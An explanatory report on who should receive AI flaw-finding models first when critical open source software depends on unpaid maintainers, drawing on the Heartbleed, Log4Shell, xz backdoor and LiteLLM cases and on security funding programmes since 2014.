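# Who should get defensive AI first when critical software depends on unpaid maintainers

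## Open source software, its maintainers and AI that finds flaws

Open source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and use without paying. Nearly all commercial software contains some. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2024) cites a scan by the security firm Synopsys of 1,067 codebases in 17 industries, which found open source code in 96% of them. Banks, hospitals, utilities and governments run it, mostly inside products they bought. Large companies pay staff to write part of it, while other parts come from one person working in the evenings.

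Since April 2026, AI companies have given their strongest models for finding security flaws to chosen defenders before anyone else. Deciding who gets this help first is awkward when critical software depends on unpaid maintainers.

### From one author to a water utility

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a programmer writes a small library (code for use in other programs) that opens compressed image files, and puts it on GitHub, a large code-hosting site. The developer of a photo-resizing package includes the library rather than write the same code again. A team that builds a framework for websites then includes the resizing package. A contractor uses the framework to build a billing portal and sells it to a water utility, whose customers upload photos of their meters. The utility now runs the programmer's library, though nobody there has heard of it and quite possibly the contractor hasn't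 either.

Each of these inclusions is a dependency. The portal depends on the framework directly and on the library indirectly, two steps away. "Upstream" refers to the project where the code is written, which here is the programmer's page on GitHub. "Downstream" refers to everyone who builds on that code or runs it. A maintainer reviews changes to a project, releases new versions and answers security reports. The programmer is her library's only maintainer.

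The utility could in principle find out what it runs if the contractor supplied a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of an application's components. But the vast majority of open source applications don't come with one, despite American and European mandates, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, a summary of a paper written for the technology policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

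The records that do exist are incomplete. When Vlad Miricioiu, director of the Software Stewardship Lab, asked companies to pay the maintainers they rely on, the companies asked him who those people were, so he scanned their software dependencies. He explains in RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026) that the scans fell short because a program can contain other code in compiled form that is not listed in the project's dependency files.

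### Flaws, patches and disclosure

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in code that lets an outsider make a program do something its operator doesn't want. Suppose each image file includes the picture's size, and the library sets aside that much memory without checking that the rest of the data will fit. A file with a false size then overwrites the memory next to it. An exploit is a working attack on a flaw. Here it would be a file, which the attacker could send in as a meter photo, that overwrites the memory so that the server runs the attacker's commands. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists, so called because defenders have had zero days to prepare.

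A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. In this case a single line might do. The programmer releases a new version of the library, then the resizing package, the framework and the portal must each adopt the update and release a new version in turn, and finally the utility has to install the result. According to the ACM paper, every component in an application with many open source components needs its own patch and re-release, in sequence. Where several programs on a machine load one shared copy of a library, a single update fixes them all, but it doesn't fix a copy that a contractor compiled into a product two years ago.

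Most researchers who find a flaw follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maintainer privately and wait an agreed time before publishing. The usual window is 90 days, a norm that Google's Project Zero team did much to establish. If there is no patch by then, the finder may publish anyway, reasoning that attackers may find the same flaw and that users who know about it can at least protect themselves. The window gives a software company time to act, but it helps much less when a project's maintainer is ill or has lost interest.

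A published flaw usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public entry with a unique number that names the flawed software and the affected versions. Security teams downstream compare these records with the software they run. The utility's team could search its inventory for the library's name and find nothing. Drawing on more than 700 survey responses from users, *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) found that maintaining open source software at scale is a growing burden for the organisations that use it.

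### How many maintainers are unpaid, and how many work alone

The most quoted figure comes from Tidelift, a company that collected money from firms and passed it on to maintainers. In its mid-2024 survey, 60% of maintainers chose "unpaid hobbyist" to describe themselves, the same share as a year earlier. *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* (Grams, 2024) reports that 44% of all respondents were unpaid and would appreciate pay, while 16% were unpaid and didn't want any. Another 24% earned some of their income from maintaining, and 12% earned most or all of it that way. The survey covered 437 maintainers, 45% of them with more than ten years' experience, according to heise online's *Many open source maintainers quit*. Of those who answered, 22% had already given up maintaining a project and 38% were considering it.

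Among unpaid maintainers, 61% worked alone, compared with 26% of paid ones. That works out to about 37% of the sample, or some 160 people, who were both unpaid and working alone. Grams leaves the cause open, since money may attract co-maintainers, or large projects may attract both money and co-maintainers. Lone maintainers also can't follow some standard security advice. The group that writes SLSA, a set of standards for protecting software from tampering, had to drop mandatory two-person review of every change from version 1.0 because so many projects have no second person to do it.

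These numbers cover only the maintainers who chose to answer, and their projects may not matter to a bank. They also predate the restricted models of 2026. Census III, a study by the Linux Foundation (the largest open source non-profit) and Harvard University, is the better source on software that companies are known to use. It drew on more than 12 million observations of open source libraries in applications at over ten thousand companies. *Open Source Usage Trends and Security Challenges Revealed in New Study* (Bly, 2024) announced the study's conclusion that only a handful of contributors develop much of the most widely used software.

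A newer count is more specific but much rougher. Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects Run on 1 or 2* (2026) reports a Reddit user's tally of who wrote every change to 23 core projects. Eleven relied on one or two people. The list includes sudo, which lets administrators run commands with full privileges, and tz, the database computers use for the world's time zones. One person picked the 23, so the count is weak evidence about open source in general. It also covers only who writes code, and a project with a single author may have other people who review the code or an employer who pays for the work. Still, the count agrees with the Census finding, and it probably supports saying that about half of a list of well-known core projects rely on one or two people.

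Few maintainers are security specialists. In 2024, Ayala and colleagues surveyed 80 maintainers, all from projects with a known past flaw, and interviewed 22 of them. Some still let people report flaws in public, where attackers can read them, and some ignored reports altogether. They most often wanted help analysing and sorting reports, help setting up security features, and money set aside for security work. Ayala and colleagues also cite earlier interviews with 27 maintainers, only five of whom knew of anyone with a security role in their project.

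### Why one model serves both attack and defence

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find software flaws, and often write working exploits, with little human help. Zemlin (2026), who heads the Linux Foundation, writes in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that models became much better at coding in late 2025 and also turned out to be very good at finding unknown flaws. Zemlin adds that these models often chain several flaws together into a more serious attack.

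It's hard to give a model the skill to find flaws without also giving it the skill to exploit them. Suppose a model reads the image library's code, finds the missing size check, builds a file with a false size and uses it to crash the library. A defender sends that file to the maintainer as evidence, while an attacker extends it into an exploit and uploads it to the water utility. Both do the same work up to the crash, so an AI company that wants to favour defenders has a strong reason to control who uses the model. The ACM paper expresses doubt that this will help much, because general-purpose models keep getting stronger.

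After the crash, the attacker needs one flaw that works against one target that hasn't installed the patch, while the defender has to complete three kinds of work that require different skills and often different people.

Finding produces candidate findings, possible flaws that nobody has checked yet. Models make these cheap.

Proving, which security teams call triage, means checking whether a candidate flaw is real, new and serious. Teams check whether the released version of the library crashes or only a test build, whether an outsider can reach the faulty code, and whether someone has already reported it. Mistakes at this stage waste time. The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that false alarms from scanning tools raised security workloads by 30%.

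Repairing a flaw means changing the code without breaking the programs that rely on it. The programmer must add the size check, make sure that odd but harmless images still open, perhaps patch older versions that people still use, and publish a release. Models can also help. Zorz notes that Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open source projects between April and October 2025, some of them in projects of up to 4.5 million lines. But somebody with the authority to release the software still has to judge each fix, and in a one-person project only the maintainer can do that. Finding flaws faster does not by itself increase a project's repair capacity, which is the number of reported flaws it can check, fix and release patches for in a given time.

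In a pilot described by Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open source projects. Even if "thousands" meant only two thousand, fewer than one raw finding in twenty became a report. That ratio suggests how much sorting maintainers would have had to do if GitHub and Microsoft had forwarded everything, though it isn't an error rate, since several findings can point to the same flaw. The reports still averaged more than 16 per project, and each one needed a repair.

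### The question in three parts

"Who should get defensive AI first" therefore covers three decisions:

1. Who may use the model?
2. Who receives its findings?
3. Who does the repair?

These questions can have different answers. The programmer might get free use of a cyber-capable model but have no free evening to run it. A company might scan her library and send her twelve well-documented reports, which she reads a month later. Or a paid engineer might write patches for her to approve, so she wouldn't need the model. Access to the model might help the utility inspect its own systems, but it can't install a fix that nobody upstream has released. An arrangement can look generous on the first question and still leave a small project no safer if nobody has settled the third.

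### From April to December 2026

On 10 March, shortly before the first restricted launch, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that AI agents were burdening volunteer maintainers, but also that an agent from the security company Aisle had found three flaws in OpenSSL, a very widely used encryption library.

On 7 April Anthropic and its partners launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected large companies and the Linux Foundation access to the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Zemlin wrote that maintainers would get the tools free. That month Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, said that worthless AI-written security reports had stopped arriving. He was instead getting more and more good reports, nearly all made with AI help, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest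 open-source projects*.

The public saw the strain in the week of 19 October, when many websites went down in an incident involving PHP, a programming language used by nearly 70% of sites. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Quintin (2026) argued in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that such an important system shouldn't depend on a few volunteers, and that corporations should contribute money and people. On 17 November GitHub and Microsoft published the results of their pilot.

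By early December AI companies were still giving selected defenders their strongest flaw-finding models first, and had added scans, grants and repair teams for open source. It is hard to tell how much of this help has reached projects like the image library. Each project runs its own affairs, and according to the ACM paper, figures on AI's effects across all of them are hard to collect.

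## What went wrong in OpenSSL, Log4j, xz and later package attacks

There are no good figures on where AI help has gone, but projects and governments have investigated and documented the failures that preceded it. Heartbleed (2014) and Log4Shell (2021) were accidental flaws that nobody noticed for years. The xz backdoor (2024) and the LiteLLM compromise (2026) were takeovers, in which an attacker gains the power to publish a project's releases, through its people or its accounts, and ships malicious code under the project's name. A model that reads code may well find an accidental flaw, but a project often contains no bad code for it to find before a takeover.

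### Heartbleed, 2014

A large share of the world's websites used OpenSSL to encrypt their traffic. In early 2014 a handful of people maintained it, and only one of them, Stephen Henson, worked on it full time. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, wrote that April that donations came to about $2,000 a year. Most of the project's income came from consulting and support contracts, which tended to pay for the work particular customers wanted, and customers didn't order reviews of old code.

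The weakness was in a feature called the heartbeat, which lets two computers check that their connection is still open. One sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length matched the message. An outsider could send one word, state a length of 64 kilobytes, and receive the word followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory. That might include passwords, or the private key that proves a website's identity. This resembles the missing size check in the image library, but it let attackers read memory rather than overwrite it.

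Robin Seggelmann, then a doctoral student in Germany, wrote the feature. Henson reviewed and accepted it on 31 December 2011, and it went out in a release in March 2012. Two years later, in spring 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish testing company, independently found the flaw, and OpenSSL published a fix on 7 April.

A team led by Zakir Durumeric, then at the University of Michigan, estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites had been open to the attack. They found no sign of large-scale exploitation before the announcement, but attacks began within a day. Attackers took the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers from the Canada Revenue Agency. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost. Much of it was the labour of installing the fix and then replacing keys, because operators couldn't tell whether anyone had copied them.

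A better flaw finder would clearly have helped. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck tested the old version of OpenSSL with a free fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program malformed input until something breaks. It found Heartbleed within hours. Roughly similar tools existed before the bug was announced, so the project probably lacked someone with the time to run them. The case for a second reviewer is weaker, because the code had one and he missed the error. Marquess thought the project needed at least half a dozen full-time people. That would have given Henson more time for each change and might have allowed some testing too.

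Faster patching downstream would also have helped, and Durumeric's team tested a way to encourage it. About three weeks after the announcement, they emailed the operators of some of the machines that were still vulnerable and held back the emails to the rest. The operators who got an email patched at a rate nearly 50% higher than those who didn't. Sending the emails took little effort and did not require finding new flaws.

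### Log4Shell, 2021

Log4j is a library that records, or logs, what a Java program does. The Apache Software Foundation, a charity that hosts several hundred open source projects, gives it a legal home but doesn't pay its developers. Ralph Goers, one of the main developers, worked on it in his spare time and had three sponsors on GitHub when the Log4j vulnerability became public.

The Log4j flaw was a feature working as designed. Log4j could fill in parts of a log entry automatically, sometimes by looking something up on another computer. If an entry contained text in a certain format, Log4j would contact whatever computer the text named and could run code from it. Programs routinely log what strangers type, such as usernames, so a stranger could take control of a server by typing into a login box. The team added the feature in 2013 at a user's request, and it went unchallenged for eight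 years.

Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team privately reported the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021. By 9 December, with the fix barely ready, a method for exploiting it was public. Cloudflare later found attempts to exploit the flaw in its traffic from 1 December, so somebody knew about it before it became public. The first fix was incomplete, and the volunteers put out three more releases before the end of the year.

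Jen Easterly, then head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), called the flaw in Log4j, a project with no paid staff, one of the most serious of her career. CyberScoop's *Open-source security is posing challenges governments can’t easily solve* reports that it had the potential to affect hundreds of millions of devices. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government panel that investigated, concluded that swift action by industry and government had averted a disaster. The board recorded that a single cabinet department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, roughly a year's work for sixteen people.

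The board described the people behind such projects as a "thinly-resourced, volunteer-based open source community" without the means to have experts audit its code. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* quotes the Log4j team, which had taken a GitHub security course, as saying that if the training had existed five years earlier, "maybe Log4Shell wouldn't be here today". GitHub was promoting its own course, so the quotation is weaker evidence. But it fits the timing, because two researchers had explained the danger of this Java lookup mechanism at a large security conference in 2016. Over the next five years, apparently nobody who knew about the danger looked at Log4j, or at least nobody told the team.

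A flaw finder would have helped with Log4j too, but a different kind from the one that catches Heartbleed. Fuzzers mostly detect crashes, and this flaw didn't cause one. Finding it required reading the feature's code, understanding what it allowed, and checking who controlled the logged text. Human auditors do this, and cyber-capable models increasingly do too, so Log4Shell is a fairly good argument for giving volunteers such models. A second reviewer would have helped only if they knew about this class of attack.

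Once the flaw was public, though, most of the damage depended on downstream users patching their software. Google's open source security team found that more than 80% of the affected Java packages depended on Log4j indirectly, through other packages. Their owners often had to wait for someone else to update first, as the water utility would. The review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. A model could have spared everyone this work by catching the flaw in 2013, but by December 2021 it could mainly have helped organisations search their systems for Log4j.

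### The xz backdoor, 2024

xz is a set of compression tools that comes with nearly every version of Linux. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it more or less alone, and nobody paid him.

In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes to Collin, who maintained xz. The following spring, people unknown on the project's mailing list began complaining that Collin worked too slowly. One, who signed as Jigar Kumar, pushed for a new maintainer. Mensching (2024) goes through the exchange email by email in *a microcosm of the interactions in open source projects*. Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, but that his ability to care had been "fairly limited mostly due to longterm mental health issues". He also reminded his critics that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Mensching asks whether Kumar was an accomplice. It seems likely, given how well the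 complaints served Tan, but nobody has publicly proved it or identified the person or group behind either name.

Collin told the mailing list that Tan, who had been helping him privately, might take on a larger role. By the start of 2023 Tan could add code to the project directly, and that March he published his first release. In *the x to z of exploit*, Masters describes why this help was attractive. The project had one burnt-out maintainer, contributions were waiting for attention, and releases were late. Tan eased these problems and kept doing honest work for about another year.

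On 24 February 2024 Tan released xz 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor. Version 5.6.1 followed two weeks later. The backdoor interfered with SSH, the standard way for administrators to log in to a distant server, so that anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the machine. SSH doesn't use xz itself, but some Linux distributions (packaged versions of the operating system) had modified their SSH servers in a way that indirectly loaded part of xz.

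Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor by accident. He noticed that SSH logins on a test machine were using a surprising amount of processing power, and he had also seen odd errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a login attempt that should have failed in 0.3 seconds was taking 0.8. He first assumed that someone had tampered with the copy in Debian, the distribution he was using, but then traced the problem to the xz project's own releases. He disclosed it publicly on 29 March, and said in the same message that he isn't a security researcher.

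Direct damage was small because the backdoor had been available for five weeks and distributions had adopted it mostly in pre-release versions. Distributions went back to older versions, and GitHub suspended Tan's and Collin's accounts, restoring Collin's on 2 April. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, confirms that Tan created and signed both bad releases but never had access to the project's main website or the code repository hosted there. Collin then reviewed the project's code and published clean versions on 29 May, two months after Freund's message. He set up an account for donations the following January.

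xz already had a second reviewer, Tan, who was the attacker. Collin needed a colleague he had independent reason to trust, and funding might have provided one, such as an engineer employed by a company that used xz. Identity checks might also have made the attack harder, though they would burden honest volunteers. Stronger account protection would not have helped, because Tan broke into no account and used only rights that Collin had granted.

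A flaw finder would have struggled to detect the xz backdoor. According to Freund, one part of it was only in the release archives that distributions download, not in the public code repository. The rest was in files that looked like damaged test samples. A scan of the repository would have covered those files but not the step that activated them. Tan also interfered with scanning directly in 2023 by asking OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open source projects, to turn off a feature when testing xz. Google agreed, and the backdoor later relied on that feature. It is usually reasonable for scanners to follow the maintainer's settings, as they generally do, but this lets a malicious maintainer weaken the scan.

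Patching speed counted the other way round from Log4Shell. The stable distributions that wait months before adopting a new version never shipped the backdoor.

### LiteLLM, 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single way to call more than a hundred language models. Machines that run it usually hold valuable keys. A company maintains it and sells an enterprise version, and by October 2026 it employed a director of security. Attackers published malicious releases of it twice in seven months.

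The March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a widely used scanner for known security flaws. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that on 19 March attackers redirected Trivy's users to a version that collected passwords and keys. LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its build process, which gave the attackers a token, a long password that lets one program log in to another. On 24 March they used it to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the index from which most Python programmers install packages. These versions collected passwords and cloud keys from each machine that installed them. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers bypassed the company's release process and did not change its public code. Datadog Security Labs found that the same campaign had already reached Checkmarx, another security company.

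Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, an AI company, noticed the attack because his computer ran out of memory and froze. The attackers had made a programming error that caused their code to keep starting new copies of itself.

Accounts of the damage differ. LiteLLM said the bad versions were on the index for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 46 minutes and 47,000 downloads, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably more reliable because it runs the index, and the longer window would explain the larger count. Download counts also overstate the number of victims, since automated systems install the same package repeatedly. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a count of affected organisations, but an AI system wrote that summary, so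 the figure needs a better source.

Loose version requirements help explain why the malware spread so fast. PyPI calculated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the compromised versions.

The company replaced its credentials, rebuilt its release system with stricter separation between steps, and paid for an outside audit. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived ones. Despite these changes, attackers got through on 21 October.

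*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file containing a master key, which someone at the company put in a public repository in May. Colleagues quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter an experimental internal system, which held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account. From there the attacker collected the tokens of two engineers.

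Normally a LiteLLM release needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to ship bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker held two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, and thinks the attacker used two identities to attract less attention. The attack would therefore probably have been possible under the normal rule, but easier to notice.

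The malicious version was published at 11:40 UTC. Staff noticed it shortly before 13:00, and it was off PyPI by 13:23. Copies in another registry stayed up for almost an hour longer while the company woke the people who had access to that registry.

Better account protection would have helped most in both attacks, but the usual advice is not enough. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required everyone who publishes there to use two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. That made no difference in March because tokens skip that step, as the GitHub tokens did in October. Short-lived tokens, narrow permissions and promptly cancelling leaked keys would have helped more. LiteLLM was better funded than xz and had a two-person rule, and it had found the leaked key soon after the mistake. The failure in May was in repairing the problem, and finding it did not require an AI model.

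### What scanning finds and what it may miss

In September 2026 researchers at the security company Wiz used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read LiteLLM's code. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that they found a way to get past its login check and a way for a logged-in user to run commands on the server. They also scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM systems on the internet, and nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or asked for none. AI had helped to find serious accidental flaws, but fixing everything Wiz reported would not have stopped the attacker who came in a month later through the key from May, which was in a different repository.

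LiteLLM has since gone through Patch the Planet, a programme in which the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, finds flaws in open source projects and proposes fixes. LiteLLM said the fixes would come out over three to four weeks. The fixes should make the library safer, but they address a different problem from the lost key.

Timing explains part of the difference. Heartbleed sat in public code for two years and Log4Shell for eight, so a competent scan on almost any day in those years could have found them. The March versions of LiteLLM were available for two and a half hours. A programme that scans important projects once a quarter, or even once a week, would almost certainly have missed them.

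Checking every release as it comes out is more promising. A model could compare each new package with the project's public code and flag any differences, which might have caught both xz and the March attack. PyPI already relies on outside researchers who scan packages, and 13 users reported the bad LiteLLM versions. When attackers from the same campaign hit telnyx, a package for phone services, three days later, reports from trusted volunteers triggered an automatic quarantine. The quarantine still came 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload, and programmers create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day. Scanning can help against takeovers, but it has to check each release within minutes of publication, which a one-time review of a project's code doesn't do.

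Accidental flaws and takeovers also require opposite responses from users. After Log4Shell, users were advised to install the new version at once. PyPI now recommends that programmers set their tools to ignore very recent releases, such as those less than three days old. That would have protected them from both LiteLLM attacks, but not from the xz attack, which lasted five weeks. PyPI acknowledges that this conflicts with the need for urgent fixes, and some update tools skip the waiting period for security updates. If AI produces many more fixes, users will need a way to tell genuine urgent releases from malicious ones, and they will mostly have to trust what the maintainer tells them.

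More scanning may even make takeovers easier in some projects. Attackers got into LiteLLM through the scanner itself. The strangers who pressed Collin complained about unfinished work, which a large batch of valid flaw reports would also create. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Techzine that his team has seen similar patterns since xz, with attackers submitting bad changes while fake accounts praise them in the comments. He thinks language models have made those fake accounts much easier to create, while checking whether a contributor is real takes a maintainer as much effort as before, or more. Sending forty reports to a tired volunteer might also make him more likely to trust the next helpful stranger, which is speculative but resembles what happened to xz.

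Takeovers are no longer rare. According to LiteLLM's security notices, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript package index, in a single campaign in May 2026. Jack Cable, who used to work on open source security at CISA, told CyberScoop that a new compromise of this kind seems to happen every week.

### How far four famous cases can be trusted

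These cases are a poor sample because people remember them for being very large or very strange. Nobody has a list of the one-person libraries that ran for twenty years without trouble, or of the small projects whose flaws attackers exploited quietly. The takeovers are also biased toward malicious code that misbehaves in ways a user can notice. Freund noticed a half-second delay, and McMahon's computer froze. Better-written malicious code may be in other packages now.

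The cases also can't show that unpaid maintenance causes failures. OpenSSL had one full-time developer, and LiteLLM had a company behind it. Well-funded commercial products fail too. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites a finding by the security firm Mandiant that the four most commonly exploited flaws of 2024 were all in networking devices at the edge of companies' systems, which often come from large vendors with paid security teams. That same year, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world with no attacker involved. Measuring how much pay matters would require comparing failure rates in paid and unpaid projects that have similar numbers of users and are similarly attractive to attackers. The judgements above about which help would have mattered are made in hindsight. They are firmest for Heartbleed, because Böck ran the test,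 and weakest for xz, because nobody can know whether a paid colleague would have noticed what Tan was doing.

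## What funding programmes have paid for since 2014

Since Heartbleed, companies and governments have paid for security work on open source, partly to give maintainers like Henson and Collin the colleagues they lacked. Some of this support pays for fixing security problems, but some of it mostly uncovers more problems for maintainers to fix.

### Salaries, audits, training, bounties and credits

Some grants pay a salary so that someone can work on a project for months or years. Alpha-Omega, a grant programme at the Linux Foundation, gave the Python Software Foundation $160,000 to keep its security developer. Salaries probably add the most capacity to fix flaws, provided the person can get fixes approved as well as look for flaws.

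For an audit, a funder hires outside specialists to examine a project's code. They mainly report problems, but a good contract also covers some repairs. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) is a small organisation that arranges audits. OSTIF (2026) describes an audit of Jackson, a set of Java libraries for handling data, in which the auditors found 19 issues and submitted patches for 14 of them. The maintainers had to review those patches but not write them.

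A short training grant pays maintainers to spend a few weeks improving their project's defences, for example by setting up automatic scans or planning for an emergency. This may make later repairs faster, but it doesn't add people to the project.

Bounties reward people for reporting valid flaws but don't pay maintainers to fix them, so they add findings without adding repair capacity. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote in *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (June 2026) that bounty programmes were struggling with the volume of reports. It gave the example of curl, where the rate of security reports had doubled in a year.

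Credits let a project use a company's computers or AI models for free. Maintainers who use them to scan code get more findings, and those who have a model draft patches may spend less time on repairs.

### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

The Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) in the weeks after Heartbleed. By early 2015 it had about $5.5 million in commitments over three years, according to Silicon UK's *Linux Foundation's CII Continues To Fund Open-Source Security Efforts*. The CII first chose to fund OpenSSL, the remote-login tool OpenSSH, and the Network Time Protocol project (NTP), whose software sets computers' clocks. It also gave $60,000 to Werner Koch, who largely wrote the email encryption tool GnuPG by himself. Koch then raised €120,000, about twice what the CII gave him, after the news site ProPublica described his money troubles.

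Projects applying to the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) had to explain how the money would improve security and what milestones they expected to reach, and the CII and its advisory board voted on the proposals. According to Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited*, the CII prioritised work that would substantially improve the internet's security and projects that nobody else was funding. Nicko van Someren, who spoke for the CII in 2017, said that dozens or hundreds of widely used projects would struggle to respond to a serious flaw, and that the CII didn't have enough money for all the work it had to fund.

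The OpenSSL grant went well, paying for an audit and two full-time people for three years. Team members told van Someren that they had moved from firefighting to developing new features. The NTP grant went badly. The CII funded both the original project and NTPsec, a hostile fork (a rival version built from the same code), which left two understaffed projects where there had been one. The CII renewed neither project's grant for 2017.

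OpenSSL is also one of the few projects that can be compared before and after funding. It had one full-time developer in early 2014 and eight full-time consultants by August 2023, some of them in management or administration. The CII's grant accounts for only part of that growth. According to OpenSSL (2023), the project always regarded the grant as a stopgap, and most of its income since 2020 has come from support contracts. It had just over 70 of these, many with companies that needed help with old versions or a certificate for US government encryption standards. The image library's author can't raise money this way, because the companies that run her code don't know they are using it.

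### OpenSSF and the ten-point plan

Log4Shell prompted a larger funding plan. On 12 May 2022, the Linux Foundation and its security body, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), released *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022) at a Washington meeting of US officials and more than 90 executives from 37 companies (Linux Foundation, 2022). The plan covered ten areas of work, including training, code audits, better scanning and emergency help for projects under attack. Dark Reading's *Linux, OpenSSF Champion Plan to Improve Open Source Security* puts the cost at about $150 million over two years. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware together pledged $30 million, a fifth of that.

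Part of the pledge was staff and services, which are easy to withdraw. Aeva Black, who led CISA's open source security work for two years, told Cybersecurity Dive in 2025 that the commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised". Black said several of the companies moved developers from open source security to AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft didn't dispute this but said it remained deeply involved, Google said it still invested substantially, and an Amazon director said his company was spending more than it had after Log4Shell. None of the three companies gave a total, so it isn't clear how much of the $30 million was spent.

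OpenSSF put much of its effort into shared tools and services, so it often didn't have to choose between projects. It helped make package indexes safer and developed Sigstore, which lets developers sign their releases so that users can detect tampering. A lone maintainer can benefit from this work without applying for anything. One of the plan's goals was to get fixes installed faster, but Robinson of OpenSSF said that 13% of Log4j downloads were still of the flawed version nearly four years after Log4Shell.

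### Alpha-Omega

Google and Microsoft started Alpha-Omega in February 2022 with $5 million, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*. Under "Alpha" it pays for work at critical projects, and under "Omega" it set out to scan at least 10,000 widely used ones. It granted just over $2.8 million in 2023, to eight organisations according to OpenSSF, and $5.8 million in 2025. For 2024, OpenSSF's version of a summary gives nearly $6 million, while Alpha-Omega's version of the same summary gives nearly $4.5 million. Grants for the three years therefore total between $13 million and $15 million.

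Projects can now apply to Alpha-Omega every quarter and get a decision within about three months. Alpha-Omega's *How to Apply* tells applicants to assume the staff know very little about their project and to explain why it is critical infrastructure. The request is reasonable, but the image library's author would struggle to meet it because she has never heard of the water utility. Alpha-Omega sets few fixed milestones, but it expects a public report every month, attendance at monthly meetings, and three blog posts over the life of the grant.

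Omega has paid for finding bugs. The security company OpenRefactory used an Alpha-Omega grant to scan popular libraries. Between August and November 2023, it scanned 1,079 projects and sent maintainers 168 bug reports, many with a suggested fix. *Finding And Fixing Bugs in Open Source Software at Scale* (Hafiz and Ahamed, 2023) reports that maintainers had accepted about 45% of the reports and disputed about 5%, while about half were still pending.

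The organisers of a 2026 grant to Drupal, a system for building websites, expected one full-time engineer to produce findings faster than volunteers could review them. They therefore split the money between a developer who writes fixes, two reviewers from Drupal's volunteer security team, someone to maintain the project's servers, and coordinators. Drupal's rules bar people from approving their own fixes, so paying the reviewers mattered as much as paying the developer. According to Farriss in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative*, the team resolved ten security issues in its first six weeks, having promised at least eight in six months. Alpha-Omega reports that the team handled 256 security advisories in the five months to the end of October.

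This is probably the best evidence that money can add repair capacity, though there is no figure for how many issues the volunteers would have resolved unpaid. Drupal also had a security team with two decades of experience, whereas a project with one maintainer has no reviewers to pay.

Some Alpha-Omega grants pay for protection against takeovers. In 2025 the Rust Foundation used one to finish introducing Trusted Publishing on the main index of Rust packages. Trusted Publishing is the system of short-lived tokens that LiteLLM adopted after it was attacked in March. AWS lists the Rust work among the year's results, along with better malware detection on PyPI.

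### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

The German government launched the Sovereign Tech Fund in October 2022, and the Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, now runs it. Parliament gave the fund €3.5 million at first and raised that to €17 million by 2024. By June 2025 the fund had put more than €24.6 million into over 60 projects around the world, according to *Funding open source* (2025), a case study from the European Commission's Open Source Observatory (OSOR). *The Sovereign Tech Fund invests in Scala* gives a later total of about €34 million for 95 projects.

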